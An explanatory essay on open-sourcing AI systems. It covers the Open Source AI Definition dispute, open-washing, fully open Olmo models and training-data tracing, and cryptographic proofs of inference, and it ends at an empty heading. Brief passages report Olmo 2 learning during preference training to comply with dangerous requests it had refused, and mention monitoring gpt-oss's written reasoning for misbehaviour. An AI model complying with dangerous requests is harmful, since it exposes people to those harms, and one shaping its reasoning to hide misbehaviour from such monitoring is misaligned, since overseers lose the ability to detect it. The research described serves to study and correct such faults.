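# Open-sourcing AI algorithms and data: transparency, or faster spread of existing techniques?

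## What can be opened, and what openness is meant to achieve

Open-sourcing an AI system means publishing some or all of the parts its developer built it from, on terms that let others use, study, change and share them. The practice comes from software. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025) recounts that users in the 1950s could read the source code of the programs on their machines. A free software movement arose in the 1980s in response to proprietary programs, and the more business-oriented label "open source" followed in the 1990s.

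Some people now want AI developers to work the same way, so that outsiders can see how the systems operate. Others argue that publication mainly spreads existing techniques to more people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this second argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), but he expected the effect to be small and, in the near term, beneficial, so the argument is not in itself a case against publishing. How far either view holds depends on which parts of a system a developer releases, and an AI system has more kinds of parts than an ordinary program.

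### The parts of an AI system

To make a model, a developer collects text, images or records and writes code to clean them and train the model. A software framework handles the underlying calculations. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit the data. Running the finished model requires more code.

| Part | What it is | What an outsider can learn from it |
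|---|---|---|
| Source code | The human-readable instructions of a program, including those that train or run a model | The steps by which the developer filtered data, trained the model or ranked results |
| Data structure | The way a system organises its information, such as the fields it stores about each person or post | Which facts about a person the system is able to take into account |
| Framework | Shared software for building and training models, such as PyTorch | Little about any particular model, since many developers use the same one |
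| Training data | The text, images or records from which a model learns its weights | Whether the model has already seen a given book, photograph or exam question |
| Weights | The numbers a model learns in training, which largely determine its behaviour | How the model responds to inputs that the developer never reported testing |
| Documentation | Written accounts of the other parts, such as a model card (design and test results) or a datasheet (a dataset's origin and contents) | What the developer claims about the system |

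*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) reports on a meeting of more than 40 researchers and practitioners on this subject. It divides a model into datasets, code and weights, and treats documentation, safeguards and licences as attributes of each. It also distinguishes the model from the product. A company that turns a model into a chatbot may add a content filter, an interface and a store of user logs, none of which comes with the weights. Someone who downloads an open model may therefore be examining something different from what the public uses.

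Much of the trouble over defining openness in AI arises because a model's behaviour depends on code, data and hardware together, and an inspector cannot always tell from the finished system what each contributed. With ordinary software, by contrast, access to the source code can help a reader explain and reproduce what a program does.

### Openness as a matter of degree

Developers can publish some of these parts and withhold others, and they can publish each one fully or partly. Bostrom called openness "a vector with multiple dimensions that each admits of degrees", meaning a list of separate measurements, one for each thing that might be open. The leading AI companies of 2016 regularly presented their research at conferences and sometimes released the code, but he noted that they were still some way from full openness. A laboratory could, in principle, install always-on webcams and microphones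 so that outsiders could follow its meetings, or hire out its staff to help other groups with similar problems.

Several of Bostrom's dimensions involve no code or data. A developer can be open about its safety techniques, about what its systems can do, and about its goals, plans and governance. Sharing safety techniques seemed entirely good to him as long as it did not reveal too much else, and he generally welcomed openness about goals. He thought openness about capabilities would help society prepare but might also intensify the race between developers. He considered data similar to source code, except that a dataset may contain private information, and many datasets serve a single application and are of little use for general research. A company could therefore be open on some dimensions and closed on others, for example by publishing a great deal about the risks it has found without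 releasing any code.

### Open-weight and fully open models

Current debate is mostly about the difference between open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and fully open models, whose developers also release the training code and training data. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), users who have only the weights can run the model on their own machines, paying only for hardware and electricity, and can fine-tune it by training it further on their own data. (The Initiative is the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software.) But these users have no record of what the model learned from, and they cannot repeat the original training with changes.

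The Initiative uses Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2, to show what the missing parts make possible. Researchers inserted new information into Olmo's training data and observed how the model memorised and forgot it. They relied on the full dataset and on checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. With only the final weights, they could not have resumed the original training from a midway point.

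Open-weight releases also vary in how much else they include. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published the weights and training methods of its R1 model but not the training data, as Smith, Patel and colleagues note in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026).

### The dispute over "open source"

The Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024, after a consultation that began in 2022. An AI system qualifies if anyone may use it for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it and share it. These four freedoms come from the free software movement. As a precondition, people must have the system in the form best suited to modifying it. For a machine-learning system, that means the parameters (chiefly the weights), the complete code used to train and run the system, and what the definition calls "data information".

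Data information is the contested item because it is less than the data itself. The developer must supply "sufficiently detailed information" for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. This includes a complete description of all the training data, even data the developer cannot share, covering its origin, selection, labelling and filtering. The developer must also list the data that is publicly available or obtainable from third parties, including for a fee, and say where to get it. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* is stricter than the definition's text on one point, saying that developers must share any data that others may freely copy, modify and reshare.

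The Initiative defends this compromise on legal and technical grounds. Developers are often allowed to train on data that they are not allowed to redistribute, such as medical records, and even "public domain" has different meanings in different countries. On this view, a rule that required all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. The technical argument is that training data does not play the same role for a model as source code does for a program. Practitioners do not necessarily need the data to change a trained model, and the volunteer groups who helped to draft the definition rated the training and data-processing code as more important for that purpose.

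By December 2024, at least 20 organisations, including Mozilla, had endorsed the definition. That month, Cassel's *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (2024) reported growing discontent with it. Bradley Kuhn, in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* (2024), objected that the term now departed significantly from the views of most software freedom advocates. His employer, the Software Freedom Conservancy, considered the text useful as initial recommendations but premature as a definition. The Free Software Foundation took a stricter position in slides for the FOSDEM developers' conference in February 2025, arguing that training data should be free and that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch as well as adjust it.

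The Initiative's technical argument is persuasive for modifying a model, since adjusting existing weights takes far less computing than starting again. It is weaker for studying one. A dataset description contains only what the developer reports, so a reader who wants to check whether the data includes a particular book, or whether the filtering worked as described, needs the data itself. The Initiative concedes in its own answers that freely shareable data gives users the best way to study a system. The critics therefore seem to have the better case on transparency, although the legal obstacles are real and their stricter standard does not remove them.

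Loose use of the label has also led to accusations of open-washing. Smith and colleagues use the term when a developer markets a system as open, to influence policymakers, regulators and customers, but withholds the components outsiders would need to scrutinise or reuse it. A frequent example is Meta's Llama models, which Meta promotes as open source. Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* reported that the company released them under a modified licence and did not disclose its data sources. When volunteers tested the Initiative's definition on existing models, Llama 2 failed, as did models from Microsoft, Mistral and X. Five passed, including Olmo and Google's T5. Paris and colleagues note that open-washing is hard to identify while people disagree about what openness requires. Some researchers therefore prefer graded schemes, which record what a developer has released, component by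 component.

### Transparency and diffusion

A licence or definition can establish what people may do with a system, but not what they gain from doing it. Paris and colleagues analysed 98 concepts of openness from many academic fields and found that scholars define them by the properties of the open thing, the actions it permits, or its hoped-for effects. In arguments about AI, it is easy to confuse actions with effects and assume that a system is transparent because anyone may download it.

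Basdevant and colleagues list at least a dozen purposes for opening AI. Some involve seeing into a system, such as auditing it, finding its bugs or equipping regulators to assess its risks. Others involve possessing a system, such as making procurement cheaper, depending less on a single vendor or having building blocks for new products.

A claim that a system is transparent can be tested only if it specifies which outsider is asking and what they want to know. The system is transparent to that person on that question if they can answer it and check the answer. A rejected loan applicant who wants to know which facts counted against her gets no help from a file of weights. A researcher who wonders whether test questions were in a model's training data needs to see that data. A regulator checking whether the code on a public website is the code in use needs some access to the running system,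 which publication alone does not provide.

Diffusion is the spread of an existing technique or capability to people who did not have it. They do not have to understand the technique, so a firm that downloads a model and uses it has acquired the capability even if nobody there studies how it works. A single release can bring about both transparency and diffusion, because researchers can study the same file that firms deploy, and software is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less of it for others. The balance between the two effects depends on which part is released. A thorough datasheet may answer many questions while giving a competitor little to build with. Weights small enough to run on a laptop can spread a capability widely but reveal little about where it came from.

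### From open frameworks to the dispute of 2026

In the mid-2010s the large AI companies published a good deal. Bostrom described researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu posting their latest papers on public servers, and all four companies had released machine-learning frameworks under open-source licences. Google's TensorFlow and, a little later, Facebook's PyTorch became standard tools. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research company with openness in its name. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code and would share any patents with the world, but it did not promise to publish everything.

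OpenAI changed its release practice as its language models improved. In 2019 it at first held back the full version of GPT-2, citing the danger of misuse, and released it in stages over the year. It never released the weights of its successor, GPT-3 (2020), and it kept the later models behind ChatGPT closed too. According to TechTarget's *Belatedly, OpenAI releases two new open weight models*, this drew criticism that the company had strayed from its open background. Meanwhile, Meta, DeepSeek and others released the weights of their own models.

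In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) cites both purposes of openness. The company hoped to enable "safer, more transparent AI development" and to lower barriers for emerging markets and for smaller organisations without the budget for proprietary models. It published the weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, along with the tokenizer (which splits text into the units a model reads) and sample code for running the models. The larger model fits on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, and the smaller needs 16 GB.

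The announcement describes the training data only briefly, as a mostly English, text-only dataset focused on science, coding and general knowledge, with some material related to chemical, biological and nuclear hazards filtered out. The European Open Source AI Index's *GPT OSS* entry, which covers fourteen items from data to licences, is blank under training data and training code. Goldman, in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (2025), interpreted the release as an attempt to leave the "wrong side of history" while keeping the company's most valuable intellectual property private. Researchers did gain something, because OpenAI had not directly trained the models' written-out reasoning to look acceptable, so that outsiders could study it for signs of misbehaviour. Overall, though, the release was more useful for running a capable model than for learning how OpenAI makes one.

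By 2026 open weights had become a political issue. In July, amid argument over the models' security and their effect on national economies, a group of companies including Nvidia and Microsoft urged American policymakers not to restrict open weights. The Open Source Initiative agreed in September that open weights widen access and sustain competition, but it wanted policymakers to look beyond them. It argued that weights give users some insight into why a model gave a certain answer and whether to trust it, but that users cannot fully settle these questions without the training code and either the data or a detailed account of it.

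## The case for open algorithms and data as transparency

The Open Source Initiative's complaint about weights grew out of the free software movement, whose members hold that people who depend on a program should be able to find out what it does. They regard the freedom to study a program as a right of every user, including those who cannot read code, because they can ask someone who can. Without that freedom, users have only the developer's account of how the program works. Supporters of open AI apply the same reasoning to systems that rank posts, screen job applicants or answer medical questions.

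Organisations that make this case stress different benefits. The Open Source Initiative argued that rising cybersecurity incidents have made it more important for users to be able to verify a model's output. Hanna Hajishirzi, who directs language research at Ai2, complained in IBM's *Trustworthy AI* that the public has no real understanding of why closed models behave as they do. Krikorian (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, wrote in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that most people want the power to "shape, audit, and improve" the systems they depend on. Giandana Gigena (2026), writing for the digital rights group Access Now in *Openness in AI development*, presented openness as a way to give people more agency over AI.

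Agency and transparency overlap only partly. Krikorian's advice that developers keep a second, open model ready so that they can leave a vendor cheaply concerns only agency. The transparency claim depends on outsiders being able to "audit" a system, so it is plausible only if they have a practical way to use the published files to answer their questions.

### Four ways to learn from a release

Outsiders can examine an open system by reading the code, running it again, searching the training data, or changing one part and seeing what follows. To see how these methods differ, suppose a city welfare office uses a program to score housing benefit claims from 0 to 100. Claims that score above 65 go to an investigator, and those claimants wait weeks for payment. A local advice charity notices that many of its clients are waiting, and the office agrees to publish the whole system.

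A volunteer programmer reads the code first and finds the threshold of 65, which the office had never announced. She also finds that when a claimant leaves the income box blank, the program records an income of zero instead of asking again. She needs no statistics to find either. But the scoring is a single line that passes the claimant's details to a trained model, and the code doesn't show what the model does with them. The code also doesn't prove that the office is running the version it published.

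The data structure is the list of fields in each claim record: household size, income, rent, postcode, number of moves in the past two years, and whether the claimant used a translated form. The charity learns from this list which facts the program can take into account, and nationality is not one of them. The list does not show how much each fact counts, or whether the use of a translated form serves as a proxy for nationality.

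How much the weights reveal depends on the kind of model. Suppose the office uses a simple formula that starts every claim at 20 points and adds 15 for each move and 20 for a translated form. A claimant who has moved twice scores 50 and gets her money. Her neighbour, identical except for the translated form, scores 70 and waits. Anyone could check this by adding up the points. If the office had instead trained a neural network with a million weights, no single number would correspond to the translated form, and reading the file would not explain the neighbour's score.

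The charity could still run the network. It could submit the same claim twice, changing only whether the form was translated, and compare the scores. It could repeat this for thousands of other claims, of kinds the office never tested. This would measure the penalty for a translated form but not explain its cause. If the charity also had the training code and data, it could repeat the training and check that the published procedure produces a model like the one in use.

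The volunteer looks for an explanation in the training data, which consists of 80,000 old claims that the office marked as honest or fraudulent. Of these, 10,000 were made on translated forms. Suppose that 2 per cent of claims in both groups were in fact fraudulent, but that investigators examined 40 per cent of the translated forms and only 10 per cent of the rest. They would have caught 80 frauds among the 10,000 translated claims and 140 among the other 70,000. The recorded fraud rate would then be four times as high for translated forms (0.8 per cent against 0.2 per cent), purely because investigators examined a larger share of them. The volunteer can see this imbalance in the records, but she cannot tell from them alone whether the model learned the pattern. Publishing the records in full would also expose the finances of 80,000 people.

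The volunteer could retrain the model on only the claims that investigators had picked at random, keep everything else the same, and measure the penalty again. If the penalty disappeared, she would have good evidence that the uneven checking caused it. This is the most informative of the four methods but also the most demanding, since it requires the code, the data and enough computing power to train a model. Even then, the charity would learn only why the model scores claims as it does, and would still have no power to make the office change it.

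### Fully open language models

Reading a language model's training code and weights reveals little, because the code is fairly generic and nobody can read billions of weights. Researchers have therefore relied on the other three methods, which work best on fully open models. *OLMo* (2024), the paper that introduced Ai2's first such model, names Pythia and BLOOM as the most open earlier efforts, since their makers released training code, checkpoints and data.

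The research group EleutherAI released Pythia in 2023 as a family of models of different sizes. The models share one training recipe, so researchers can attribute differences between them to size and not to a change of data. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, researchers have used Pythia's checkpoints to investigate how models memorise information and develop new capabilities. But Pythia is now dated, as its largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test, and can take in only 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at a time.

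Ai2 has since released several generations of Olmo. For Olmo 2, a family with up to 32 billion parameters, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists all the training and evaluation code, datasets, checkpoints and logs as part of the release, and claims performance competitive with open-weight models of similar size, such as Llama 3.1. Ai2 again published every stage of the model's development with *Olmo 3* in November 2025. One motive was distrust of the figures some companies reported. Hajishirzi told IBM that her team had questioned these figures and wanted to be sure they did not come from selectively chosen tests.

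Ai2 released the newest suite, Olmicro, on 30 November 2026 and designed it for people with modest computing budgets. It has five models, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and 1,707 checkpoints saved during training. Ai2 says the initial training of the smallest model takes about a day on one machine with eight graphics processors, which a university department could afford. The largest needs sixteen such machines for about a week. A trend line that Ai2 fitted to the four smaller models predicted the largest one's average benchmark score to within 0.3 points, so lessons from small experiments may well apply to larger models within this narrow range. The result doesn't show whether they apply to the far larger systems that most people use.

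### Searching the training data

A language model's training data is too large to read, so searching it requires special tools. The best known is OLMoTrace, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) presented as the first system to connect a model's answers to its full training data in real time. For the largest Olmo 2 model, that data is 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens.

The tool relies on an index called a suffix array, which in effect lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. A computer can find a phrase in this list by repeatedly halving the part it still has to search, which takes about forty steps even for trillions of tokens.

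When a user asks for a trace, OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. Most are commonplace, so it keeps only the most distinctive, which tend to be long and contain rare words. It keeps about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, or 23 for an answer of 458 tokens, the average length in the developers' test. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how well they match the whole conversation. In that test, the search took 4.46 seconds on average. The results were relevant but not precise. GPT-4o, which the developers used as a judge after comparing it with a human expert, gave the top document an average score of 1.82 out of 3.

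Liu and colleagues demonstrate the tool with three examples. It found the source of a sentence about Seattle's Space Needle, so a user can open the original web page and judge whether to trust it. It traced a phrase in a supposedly creative Tolkien-style story to fan fiction about hobbits. When Olmo correctly solved a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the tool showed that one line of the calculation appeared verbatim in the training data. This last example is relevant to the common dispute about whether models reason or repeat their training data, although a match for one line does not mean that the model had seen the whole solution.

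The developers warn users not to treat a matching document as the cause of an answer, or as support for it. The tool also misses anything the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), which promotes a rival tool, tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it fell between 29.7 and 45.3 points behind the rival on a measure of how highly each tool ranked the true source, because every renamed variable interrupts the match. So a match is good evidence that the model had seen a phrase, but the model may have seen a source even when the tool finds no match.

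Other researchers have counted words instead of matching phrases. One team, whose work Ai2 describes, turned thousands of facts into pairs of equivalent sentences with the names in opposite orders. Olmo was more likely to accept the version that began with a common name and ended with a rare one. Because Olmo's training data is public, the researchers could compare this pattern with how often each name occurs in the data. Users of a closed model would have had to guess those frequencies.

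A study led by Kaijie Mo at the University of Texas at Austin found that Olmo 3 relies on clues in drug names, and traced this behavior to the training data. Many names indicate the type of drug, such as those ending in "-olol" for beta blockers, and a model can use that clue without having learned anything else about the drug. According to Ai2, the researchers chose Olmo 3 because they needed its weights, data, documentation and intermediate checkpoints together. A doctor could test a closed model for the same shortcut but could not find out where it came from. Outsiders have also found illegal images in LAION-5B and pirated books in Books3 by searching the datasets independently of any one model.

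### Changing one part

Searching the training data turns up possible causes of a model's behavior, but confirming one requires an experiment. The Open Source Initiative gives an example of such an experiment, in which researchers inserted new information into Olmo's training data. This appears to be the work of Hoyeon Chang and colleagues, which Ai2's *Studying how models learn* (2025) describes.

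The most striking result traces a harmful behaviour to the data that caused it. In *In-the-Wild Model Organisms*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) examined a late stage of Olmo 2's training in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. They converted each training pair and each test prompt into a list of numbers that captured differences in the model's internal activity, and looked for pairs whose lists resembled those of the prompts. By grouping the results, they could find behaviours that nobody had thought to look for, including the harmful one, whose source they confirmed by altering the data and retraining. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, describes a harmful behaviour from the same training stage in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. The 7-billion-parameter model had learned to comply with certain dangerous requests that it previously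 refused. Removing the training examples that Goodfire's method flagged, and then retraining, significantly reduced the problem. The two accounts are so similar that they are better counted as one finding.

The method does not work everywhere. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports an attempt to remove broader behaviours from a model built on a partly trained Olmo. The researchers tried several ways of identifying the training examples responsible, including methods based on Goodfire's and a second AI model that read each document. These often did worse than deleting examples at random. Perhaps a narrow fault can come from a few bad examples, while a general tendency comes from small contributions across many. If so, having all the data would not make the tendency easy to explain.

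Influence functions, another technique, estimate how much each training document contributed to a given answer without retraining the model for every document. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes how the team used them to investigate where a model's social reasoning comes from. Liu and colleagues, however, considered them too computationally intensive to apply to trillions of tokens.

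Ai2 cites several of these studies as proof that open releases let independent researchers find problems that would otherwise stay hidden. Ai2 has an interest in making this claim, and it chose which studies to publicise. Still, most of the studies depended on data that closed developers do not release, so the claim is sound for Olmo. It is less certain that the findings apply to other companies' models, because those companies train on different data.

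### Whether many readers find more faults

Another argument for publication is that it lets more people check the work. Basdevant and colleagues list "widespread scrutiny" among the reasons for opening AI, as a way to find bugs and security flaws. The programmer Eric Raymond gave the idea its best-known form in the 1990s: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow."

Opening algorithms and data to more readers can make flaws more likely to be found. If each reader has a 1 per cent chance of noticing a given flaw, the chance that at least one will notice it is 63 per cent with a hundred independent readers and 99 per cent with five hundred. These figures hold only if that many people actually read the material and do not all overlook the same things.

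Heartbleed is the standard counterexample. It was a flaw in OpenSSL, an open-source library that encrypts a large share of web traffic. A visitor's computer could send a server a short message but overstate its length, and the server would reply, without checking, with up to 64 kilobytes of its memory, sometimes including passwords or encryption keys. The faulty code was in public view from its release in March 2012 until April 2014, but apparently almost nobody read it carefully.

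Defenders of open source reply that two outsiders, a Google engineer and a Finnish security company, did eventually find the flaw independently, and that anyone could then inspect the fix. They add that OpenSSL had very little money and hardly any full-time staff, and that technology companies set up a fund for such projects soon afterwards. Closed programs contain old flaws too, so one famous case does not establish which approach leaves more of them. These are fair points, but they defend a weaker claim than Raymond's. Publishing code allows people to look for faults, but it doesn't give anyone the time or a reason to do so.

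AI may review some of the public code that people do not. In November 2024 Google reported that tests written by a language model had uncovered 26 flaws in open-source projects, including one in OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades. This is further evidence against relying on human reviewers, but also a reason to expect public code to get more scrutiny than it used to. It does not clearly favor openness, because a company can run the same tools on its private code, and attackers can run them on public code. But publication lets people check a program without its owner's permission. Krikorian reports that supporters of open models formed an alliance in 2026 to build and share security tools of their own.

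The comparison with software also weakens when it comes to fixing faults. A programmer who spots a missing check can write the correction in a few lines. Basdevant and colleagues point out that a researcher who finds that a model has absorbed false or private information usually has no simple way to remove it short of retraining. They mention projects that are exploring whether outsiders could submit small corrections to a model's weights for its maintainers to merge, as volunteers do with software. Until such a method works, outsiders can mostly just report faults, and the developer has to fix them.

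### Outsiders and safety research

Bostrom considered whether outsiders might be especially useful for making AI safe. If developers keep a system secret, outside experts cannot work on making it safer or more capable. At first glance, Bostrom wrote, openness therefore speeds up both kinds of work and favours neither.

Openness would favour safety on balance if safety work gains more from outside help than capability work does, and Bostrom suggested a reason why it might. Developers get frequent, objective feedback on capability, because a system that cannot translate a page or win a game visibly fails. They get much less feedback on safety, since a dangerous flaw may not appear until conditions change. Optimistic insiders can therefore deceive themselves about safety for longer, and groupthink in a close-knit team may reinforce the mistake. Outsiders who do not share the team's hopes could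 correct it. He compared this with the dispute over experiments that make flu viruses more transmissible, in which the flu researchers most directly involved argued with epidemiologists from a neighbouring field.

He also argued that because safety is a public good, outsiders with no stake in a product may be more likely to work on safety than the developer's own staff. Openness could have the opposite effect for an unusually altruistic and careful team, since it would let in people who care less. But he noted that most groups probably see themselves as exceptionally altruistic whether they are or not, so this exception is an easy excuse for secrecy.

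Bostrom presented the groupthink argument as speculation, and another passage of his paper counts against it. He expected safety researchers to share their work fairly freely in any case, so a general increase in openness might help capability research more than safety research. Both claims can be true, because the first is about access to the systems and the second is about the exchange of results, but they support opposite conclusions about openness, and he did not estimate which is stronger.

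The Olmo 2 case fits his argument quite well. Outside researchers found that training which improved the model overall also had a harmful side effect, which a developer watching its benchmark scores could miss. But the case cannot show that safety gained more than capability, and Ai2 also invites people to use its releases to test new training techniques and build applications. The argument also has a gap as a case for publication. An outsider can correct a team's groupthink only if she has enough access to examine the system and enough independence to report what she finds, but a developer could grant both to a chosen few without releasing anything to the public.

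## The case for checking systems without publishing them

Letting a few chosen people inspect a private system is one of several ways to check it without publishing it. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016), written by computer scientists and lawyers, makes the classic case for such methods. It discusses programs that approve loans, pick taxpayers for audit and grant visas, and argues that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair.

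They wanted accountability, meaning that someone must answer for a system's decisions and others can make that person correct the bad ones. They began with a modest standard called procedural regularity, which requires an operator to decide every case under the same rules and to fix those rules before knowing whose cases it will decide. The article acknowledges that the rules may still be bad. But until people can tell which rule the operator applied, there is little point in debating whether it was fair.

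### What published code leaves open

Analysts can check a program by reading its code or running it, but both methods have limits. According to Kroll and colleagues, experts had reviewed the code without catching the Heartbleed flaw, and the best commercial tools for finding this kind of error missed it because its structure differed slightly from what they were built to recognise. Deliberate deception is even harder to spot. Programmers hold contests to write code that miscounts votes or skims money from transactions but looks innocent to other programmers.

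Running a program reveals its behaviour only for the inputs that someone tries, and a form with thirty yes-or-no questions allows more than a billion sets of answers. Disclosure helps with this, because an analyst who has the code can find groups of inputs that the program treats alike and test one from each. Rice's theorem also rules out a single procedure that can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property. People can still prove things about particular programs, especially those written with such proofs in mind, so the article urges operators to design systems from the start so that they can be checked.

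The operator of a system can cheat even when its code is public and correct. Suppose 1,000 people enter a lottery for 50 flats. A program gives each applicant a random number, and the 50 lowest numbers win. An official who wants his cousin to have a flat can rerun the program until the cousin wins. The cousin has a 5 per cent chance each time, so 14 runs give slightly better than even odds and 90 runs, which take a computer only seconds, give a 99 per cent chance. Outsiders can't detect this by reading the code, which could have produced the winning list, or by running it again, which will give different numbers. They can't see the random numbers the official used or how many times he drew them.

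Kroll and colleagues apply this to the Diversity Visa Lottery, which the United States uses to give out a limited number of visas. Honest mistakes matter there too. In 2011 the State Department cancelled that year's results because, through a programming error, most of the winners had come from the first two days of applications.

Even when a system involves no randomness, an applicant may wonder whether the operator used the published rule in her case. The program's behaviour may depend on other software on the same machine, and someone can rewrite the log files that record what it did. Companies also change their search rankings and spam filters often, and some systems adjust themselves after every decision, so a published version may be out of date before anyone has studied it. The same doubt applies to any audit of the ranking code that X has published.

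Publication can also expose private records or tell tax cheats which signs of fraud to avoid. The risk of such evasion depends on the rule. People will manipulate a factor when they gain more than they lose by doing so, so secrecy does more to protect a rule based on easily changed details than one based on annual income. In the housing-benefit example, claimants could not undo their past moves, but they could stop using translated forms.

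In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), the communication scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticise the assumption that being able to see a system means being able to understand and govern it. They list ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. Some are familiar, such as technical complexity, change over time and harm to people whose information becomes public. Their more distinctive points concern power. Disclosure achieves little if the people who receive it cannot make the operator respond, and an operator can bury important facts by releasing too much material. The ideal also leaves individuals to find, interpret and act on information about systems they did not choose, and it wrongly presents complete secrecy and complete openness as the only options. The point about power also applies to private checks, since a claimant who receives proof that an office followed its rule is no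 better able to change the rule.

### Committing to a rule and proving that it was followed

Kroll and colleagues propose an alternative that uses two cryptographic tools. A commitment is like a sealed envelope. It fixes a value that others cannot yet read and the operator cannot later change. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about a hidden value is true without revealing anything else about the value. The operator commits to its rule before seeing any cases, then attaches to each decision a proof that the committed rule produced it.

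Take the city welfare office again, but suppose it keeps its simple points formula secret. It must commit to the formula's three numbers: 20, 15 and 20. One method, which the cryptographer Torben Pedersen published in 1991, is to pick a random number r for each secret number n, calculate 4^n × 9^r, and publish only the remainder after dividing by 227. (Real systems use numbers far too large to work with by hand.)

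| What the office hides | Secret number | Random number | Published commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 20 | 5 | 12 |
| Points for each move | 15 | 3 | 69 |
| Points for a translated form | 20 | 8 | 122 |

The random numbers hide the secrets, so 20 appears once as 12 and once as 122, but multiplying commitments still adds up the numbers inside them. A claimant who has moved twice and used the ordinary form can calculate 12 × 69 × 69, divide by 227 and keep the remainder, 155. This gives her a commitment to her score, although she does not know the formula. The office tells her that she scored 50 and that the matching random number is 11, which is 5 + 3 + 3. She calculates 4^50 × 9^11, divides by 227 and again gets a remainder of 155. To give her a false score, the office would need to find a different random number that also produced 155. That is easy with 227 but practically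 impossible with numbers of realistic size.

This simple check still leaks information, because three claimants with different circumstances could pool their scores and work out the formula. The office can avoid this by hiding the score and giving a zero-knowledge proof that it is no higher than 65, the threshold for an investigation. It subtracts the score from 65 and writes the result, 15, in binary as 001111. It then commits to each of the six digits and proves that each is a 0 or a 1 and that together they represent the difference. For each digit, the person checking sends a random challenge. The office has almost no chance of answering correctly if the digit is anything other than 0 or 1, and its answers don't reveal which of the two it is. The neighbour with the translated form scored 70, so the difference is −5. Six binary digits cannot represent that, so the office could not produce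 the proof.

Every claimant can now check that the office chose its numbers in advance and used the same ones for everybody, without learning that it deducts 20 points for a translated form. The article says that similar techniques can also prove some facts about a rule's content, such as that it ignores a particular attribute. The charity could demand proof that the last commitment, 122, contains a zero, and the office could not give it. But somebody has to think to ask for that proof, and a rule that ignored the form might still use something closely related to it, such as a postcode.

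Commitments can also repair the lottery. Before anyone applies, the operator commits to a secret starting number for its random number generator. After applications close, someone rolls dice in public, and the program combines the result with the secret number. The operator cannot choose a draw it prefers, because only one starting number fits the commitment and the operator could not have predicted the dice when it picked that number.

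### How far such proofs reach for large models

A large language model performs billions of calculations for every word, compared with a few additions for the welfare formula. Proofs for such models nevertheless take much less computing time than they used to. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a test in which an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters.

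Anthropic released a much faster prototype, FlashProve, in November 2026. With it, a provider publishes a commitment to its model's weights and attaches to each reply a proof that the committed model produced it. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. On one H100 graphics processor, it handles about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB, and a customer can check it in about 21 seconds on a single processor thread. By Anthropic's comparison, reported in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. FlashProve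 still uses 72 to 94 times as much graphics-processor time as ordinary processing of the same text.

The proof also covers a slightly different model from the one providers normally run. FlashProve requires a version that uses only whole-number arithmetic and always picks the most likely next token, while commercial services use rounded decimals and usually choose tokens partly at random. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number version's top choice at every position. An honest provider would therefore have to serve the whole-number version or accept a looser check.

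*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) makes different compromises. It covers a whole reply, including the random choices, and proves 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds for about 6.4 cents. Its whole-number version of the model agreed with the original's top choice at 86.3 per cent of positions. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, so Solberg recommends the system for open-weight models and for auditors. Publication and proof work well together for an open-weight model, because anyone can calculate the commitment from the downloaded weights and then check whether a hosting company is running that model.

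In *FlashProve-Next*, the independent researcher Song (2026) objects that proofs about a whole-number version of a model don't cover the model customers use. Song's system proves randomly chosen pieces of the ordinary computation, allowing for rounding. This guarantee is weaker because at the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. The main test also used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

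Proofs about training are further from practical use. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports up to 130.6 seconds to prove the operations it covers for a 512-token sample, on models of up to 13 billion parameters, whereas developers now train on trillions of tokens. For the near future, the most realistic use of cryptographic proofs is to let an outside evaluator confirm that the model on sale is the one she tested. She still has to test the model to find out whether it is safe or fair.

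### Access for chosen outsiders

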